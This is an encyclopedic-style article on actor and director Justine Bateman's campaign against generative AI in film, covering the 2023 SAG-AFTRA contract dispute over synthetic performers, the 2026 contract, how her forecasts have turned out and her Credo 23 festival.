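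Newsweek published her essay *AI in the Arts Is the Destruction of the Film Industry* (2023) on 17 May. In it, she introduced herself as a writer, director, former SAG board member and "coder" with a UCLA degree. She described how she expected AI to take over film-making and urged writers to fight it "now or never".

She then told LAist in an interview that she personally wanted no AI in film-making, but could not say what a union contract should contain. In early August, just before writers and studios met for the first time in three months, she gave a podcast interview that Politico published as *Justine Bateman says the AI apocalypse is coming for Hollywood*.

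The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike on 14 July. On 10 August, The Ringer's *The Doomsday AI Scenario In Hollywood* described Bateman as a consultant on AI to the union's negotiating committee. It is hard to tell how much influence she had, but the union's aims were narrower than hers. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told the World Economic Forum (2024) that the union had been "willing to partner" with the studios on AI if the contract included protections.

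On 7 November, as the talks neared their end, Bateman posted her own list of demands on X, adding that she had "not been in the room lately". *Justine Bateman Lays Out AI Protections Needed to End Strike* (Davis, 2023) reproduced the list. She demanded that only human beings play human characters. Studios could scan an actor only for the current project and only for scenes that would put the actor in mortal danger, and they would first have to explain the use in extreme detail. They could not use dead actors without a separate deal with the estate, and they could not scan background actors at all.

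Some readers objected that crowd scenes would become too expensive to film. Bateman answered with a list of old films that had used real crowds, including Cleopatra (1963), which often had 6,000 extras on set. The example was awkward because, as she pointed out, the studio had to sell land to pay for the film.

The next day she told a conference in San Francisco that there should be "no generative AI in the entertainment industry, period", according to Axios' *Justine Bateman says generative AI has no place in entertainment* (2023). She also said that consent and pay for digital doubles, computer-made copies of real actors, were essential. A ban was her ideal, and these terms were the minimum for a contract that allowed some AI. Soon after Axios published its report, the union announced a tentative deal.

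### The break with SAG-AFTRA

SAG-AFTRA (2023) announced that the union's board had approved the deal by 86% to 14%. Bateman said on television that members should vote for it only "if they don't want to work anymore". She then wrote on X that the leadership "did not take my guidance", as TheWrap reported in *Justine Bateman Slams SAG-AFTRA Deal’s AI Provisions*.

She ended a long thread on 12 November with the problem she considered most serious, which was that the contract allowed synthetic performers. These are human-looking characters that generative AI produces without copying any identifiable actor. A studio that wanted to use one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any", according to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2023). It needed an actor's consent only if the character had one of that actor's recognisable features, such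 as their eyes or nose. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) also listed the studios' ability to create synthetic performers as a key area the deal had not addressed.

Bateman could accept AI for a King Kong or a flying serpent, although she noted that it would put effects artists out of work. She wrote that letting AI play a human character was like approving the use of non-union actors, as mxdwn (2023) reported. She also argued that a film without human actors would need no set or crew, and that the union had therefore thrown "every crew member under the bus".

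The union's president, Fran Drescher, told members that "nobody was thrown under the bus" and complained that people were using social media to advance a "personal agenda", according to Screen Daily. Crabtree-Ireland gave a better answer in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023), saying that no strike, however long, could have stopped AI and that staying out would not have increased the union's leverage.

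SAG-AFTRA could also point to its gains on digital doubles. Its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, told members that in January 2023 the studios had maintained they needed no consent to create or use a replica of an actor. According to Crabtree-Ireland, the studios had proposed to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the scans for ever. Under the new contract, a studio needed "clear and conspicuous" consent, and if it used the double in an actor's place, it had to pay the actor for the days they would have worked.

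These gains were real but did not address her main objection. A synthetic performer copies no identifiable actor, so there is usually nobody whose consent a studio must obtain. Where consent was required, actors could also feel pressure to give it. Shaan Sharma, a board member who voted against the deal, told the Los Angeles Times that "consent at the time of employment isn't consent", because an actor who refused might lose the job.

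On 5 December members ratified the contract by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%. This was almost exactly the margin in 2009, when Bateman also opposed the contract and then resigned from the board. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors’ strike* (2023) noted that only the 2014 contract had passed by a larger margin since SAG and AFTRA merged. Bateman also sought help from government, saying in Fast Company Middle East's *This is how we protect the art of film and TV* that she and others were working with federal agencies to get new rules or bring back old ones.

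The gap she had identified became a major issue in the next contract. In September 2025, after a producer promoted an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood, the union said it opposed replacing human performers with synthetic ones, according to Bloomberg's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025). Before the 2026 talks, people expected the union to propose a "Tilly tax", which would require a producer who used a synthetic performer to pay the union what an actor would have earned. The studios refused to consider the tax, but agreed to use a synthetic performer in place of an actor only if it brought "significant additional value", a phrase the contract does not define.

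TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* explains how the test should work. A producer must notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with both a live actor and an actor's digital double. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than an actor's pay. Crabtree-Ireland expects each case to take about a month, which he thinks will put producers off.

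That is stronger than the 2023 clause, but it still permits what Bateman wanted the union to forbid. Chuck Slavin, a background actor quoted by the Miami Herald, complained that the new contract "normalizes" synthetic performers. Bateman made much the same complaint in 2023, but she does not seem to have commented publicly on the 2026 contract. Union members ratified the contract with more than 91% in favour.

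### Who benefits from AI in film?

Bateman thinks that technology should solve a problem. She told Emerson Collective that the iPhone did, even if people had not known they needed a computer in their pocket. But film had no shortage of writers, actors or directors, she told Fox News during the writers' strike. She concluded that the only problem AI solved in the arts was the companies' desire for wider profit margins. When the podcast's host asked whether she might use AI for ideas, she said she already had more ideas than she could write, shoot or raise the money for in her lifetime.

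AI might make it easier to raise the money for a film. Bateman took a year and a half to finance *Violet*. Difficulties like this are the basis for Representative Jay Obernolte's argument that cheaper production could mean more work for writers. Woods (2026), a film-maker, similarly argues in *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* that AI could bring stories to the screen that would otherwise never get there. Bateman responds in Film Threat's *Justine Bateman Says AI Isn’t Filmmaking as Credo 23 Film Festival Returns* (2026) that small budgets and short schedules force artists to be inventive. That may be true, but it does not help someone who cannot raise even a small budget. However, much of the money that AI saves would otherwise have paid a cast and crew.

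The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson said he "couldn't disagree more" when the host summarised her views. He accepted that producers probably wanted more money, but thought they could make it by keeping people involved. He also expected writers who embraced AI to create new kinds of films. He had studied call-centre workers who used an AI tool. The least experienced became about 35% more productive, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The result shows that AI can help people do a job without replacing them. But a caller's question usually has a right answer, which a film script does not, and professional screenwriters may have more in common with the experienced workers.

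Some of Brynjolfsson's other remarks support Bateman. He warned that replacing workers with machines concentrates wealth and power, and said the managers he talks to "instinctively focus too much on automating". His optimism about writers therefore depends on studio executives resisting a habit he considers common among managers.

### How her forecasts have turned out

In 2023 Bateman told LAist that "basically everyone will be replaced". She predicted that studios would scan actors or invent artificial ones, programs would write the scripts, and software project managers would take over from directors. Soon, she said, there would be no sets or crews. She admitted that nobody had yet made a full-length film entirely with AI, but she was willing to bet that someone was working on one.

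She was right about the technology. In June 2026 the Tribeca festival showed its first live-action feature made entirely with AI, Dreams of Violets, which is about protests in Iran, according to KQED. Studios already use AI in editing, animation and visual effects, and The Citizen's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reports that they are increasingly open about partnering with AI start-ups. But the studios have not replaced their casts and crews. Two studio sources told TheWrap in 2026 that synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them, though saying so suited the studios, which were then refusing to pay for the use of such performers.

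However, Bateman told LA Weekly in March 2026 that film work had fallen by 40% since before 2020, and by 60% in Los Angeles. Those figures do not fit the boom in production that Obernolte thought possible, but even if they are right, they do not show that AI caused the fall. Bateman blamed studios that had lost interest in making good films and had turned to AI as a result.

She also expected companies to sell films customised for each viewer, and to charge viewers extra to appear in them. People might put their own face on Luke Skywalker and an ex-wife's on Darth Vader. OpenAI's Sora app, released in September 2025, came close by letting people insert themselves into short AI-generated videos, but no big studio seems to sell feature films this way.

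Her most specific forecast, in the Newsweek essay, was that if the unions did not win strong rules in 2023, the studios would not notice a strike three years later, because they would no longer need the strikers. In 2026 the writers and the actors both settled without striking, and the San Mateo Daily Journal described the actors' talks as "drama-free". The forecast was therefore not tested, but the studios signed four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones and promised to go on using union actors "overwhelmingly", which suggests that they still needed them.

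In 2023, 2024 and 2025, Bateman also predicted that audiences would embrace AI films. She argued that plastic surgery and social media filters had accustomed people to artificial faces, and remakes to old stories. She hoped she was wrong, and so far she seems to have been. Cheng (2026) found in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* that many young people who use AI themselves still oppose it in entertainment. They might still watch a good AI film. Bateman also expected the novelty to wear off eventually. In July 2023 she said that people would begin to feel "kind of sick about it" and that something "really human" would follow.

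### Credo 23

Bateman launched Credo 23 during the 2023 writers' strike. It offered a stamp that film-makers could put on their work to show that they had made it without AI. Its council included the directors and producers Reed Morano and Matthew Weiner, the costume designer Arianne Phillips and the actor Juliette Lewis.

To qualify, they had to pledge that they had used no AI and only minimal computer effects, Screen Daily reported. Their production company also had to have signed agreements with the main film unions, so the stamp covered working conditions as well as technology. The council was to oversee verification, but the published conditions did not explain how it would catch a false pledge. That is a serious weakness, because AI may leave no visible trace in a script or a finished shot.

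The first Credo 23 festival took place in Hollywood from 28 to 30 March 2025, with 25 short films and five features. According to TheWrap's *More Human, Less Artificial*, all the proceeds went to the film-makers, except Bateman, who showed her own LOOK and FEEL, and her brother Kedric, who had a short film in the programme. Bateman hoped that the festival would one day pay each film-maker $100,000, so that a director could finance new work by visiting a few such festivals a year without relying on a studio.

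She was slightly less absolute about AI in that interview than she had been in 2023. She acknowledged it could be useful for visual effects, though that did not interest her much. She compared using it for writing, cinematography, locations or actors to telling a florist that fake flowers last longer.

The festival returned from 27 to 29 March 2026 with films from the United States, Australia, Hong Kong and Canada. Bateman added a forum where new film-makers could learn from guests such as the director Sean Baker and the producer Cassian Elwes. She told LA Weekly that experienced heads of department were leaving the industry for lack of work, which left beginners with fewer people to learn from. One film-maker who took part called the grants "beyond generous" in a review on the submissions site FilmFreeway.

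Bateman now says that people who make films with AI are in a different trade, the "AI Video Prompting Business". The distinction works for a film like Dreams of Violets, but many directors combine AI with conventional film-making. Steven Soderbergh's documentary John Lennon: The Last Interview uses both AI-generated video and archive material, as Woods points out. The director Eliza McNitt evidently still works with a crew, since she says AI tools help her communicate with it, as quoted by Loving (2026) in *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*. According to Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, a group of Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and technology people convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy published a framework in August 2026 that favours AI under human control.

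Bateman is relying on audiences to reject that compromise. In a 2026 TIME article about anime fans who had objected to Amazon's AI-generated English dubbing, she said viewers would eventually look for genuine storytelling. In 2023 she had expected audiences to welcome AI films.
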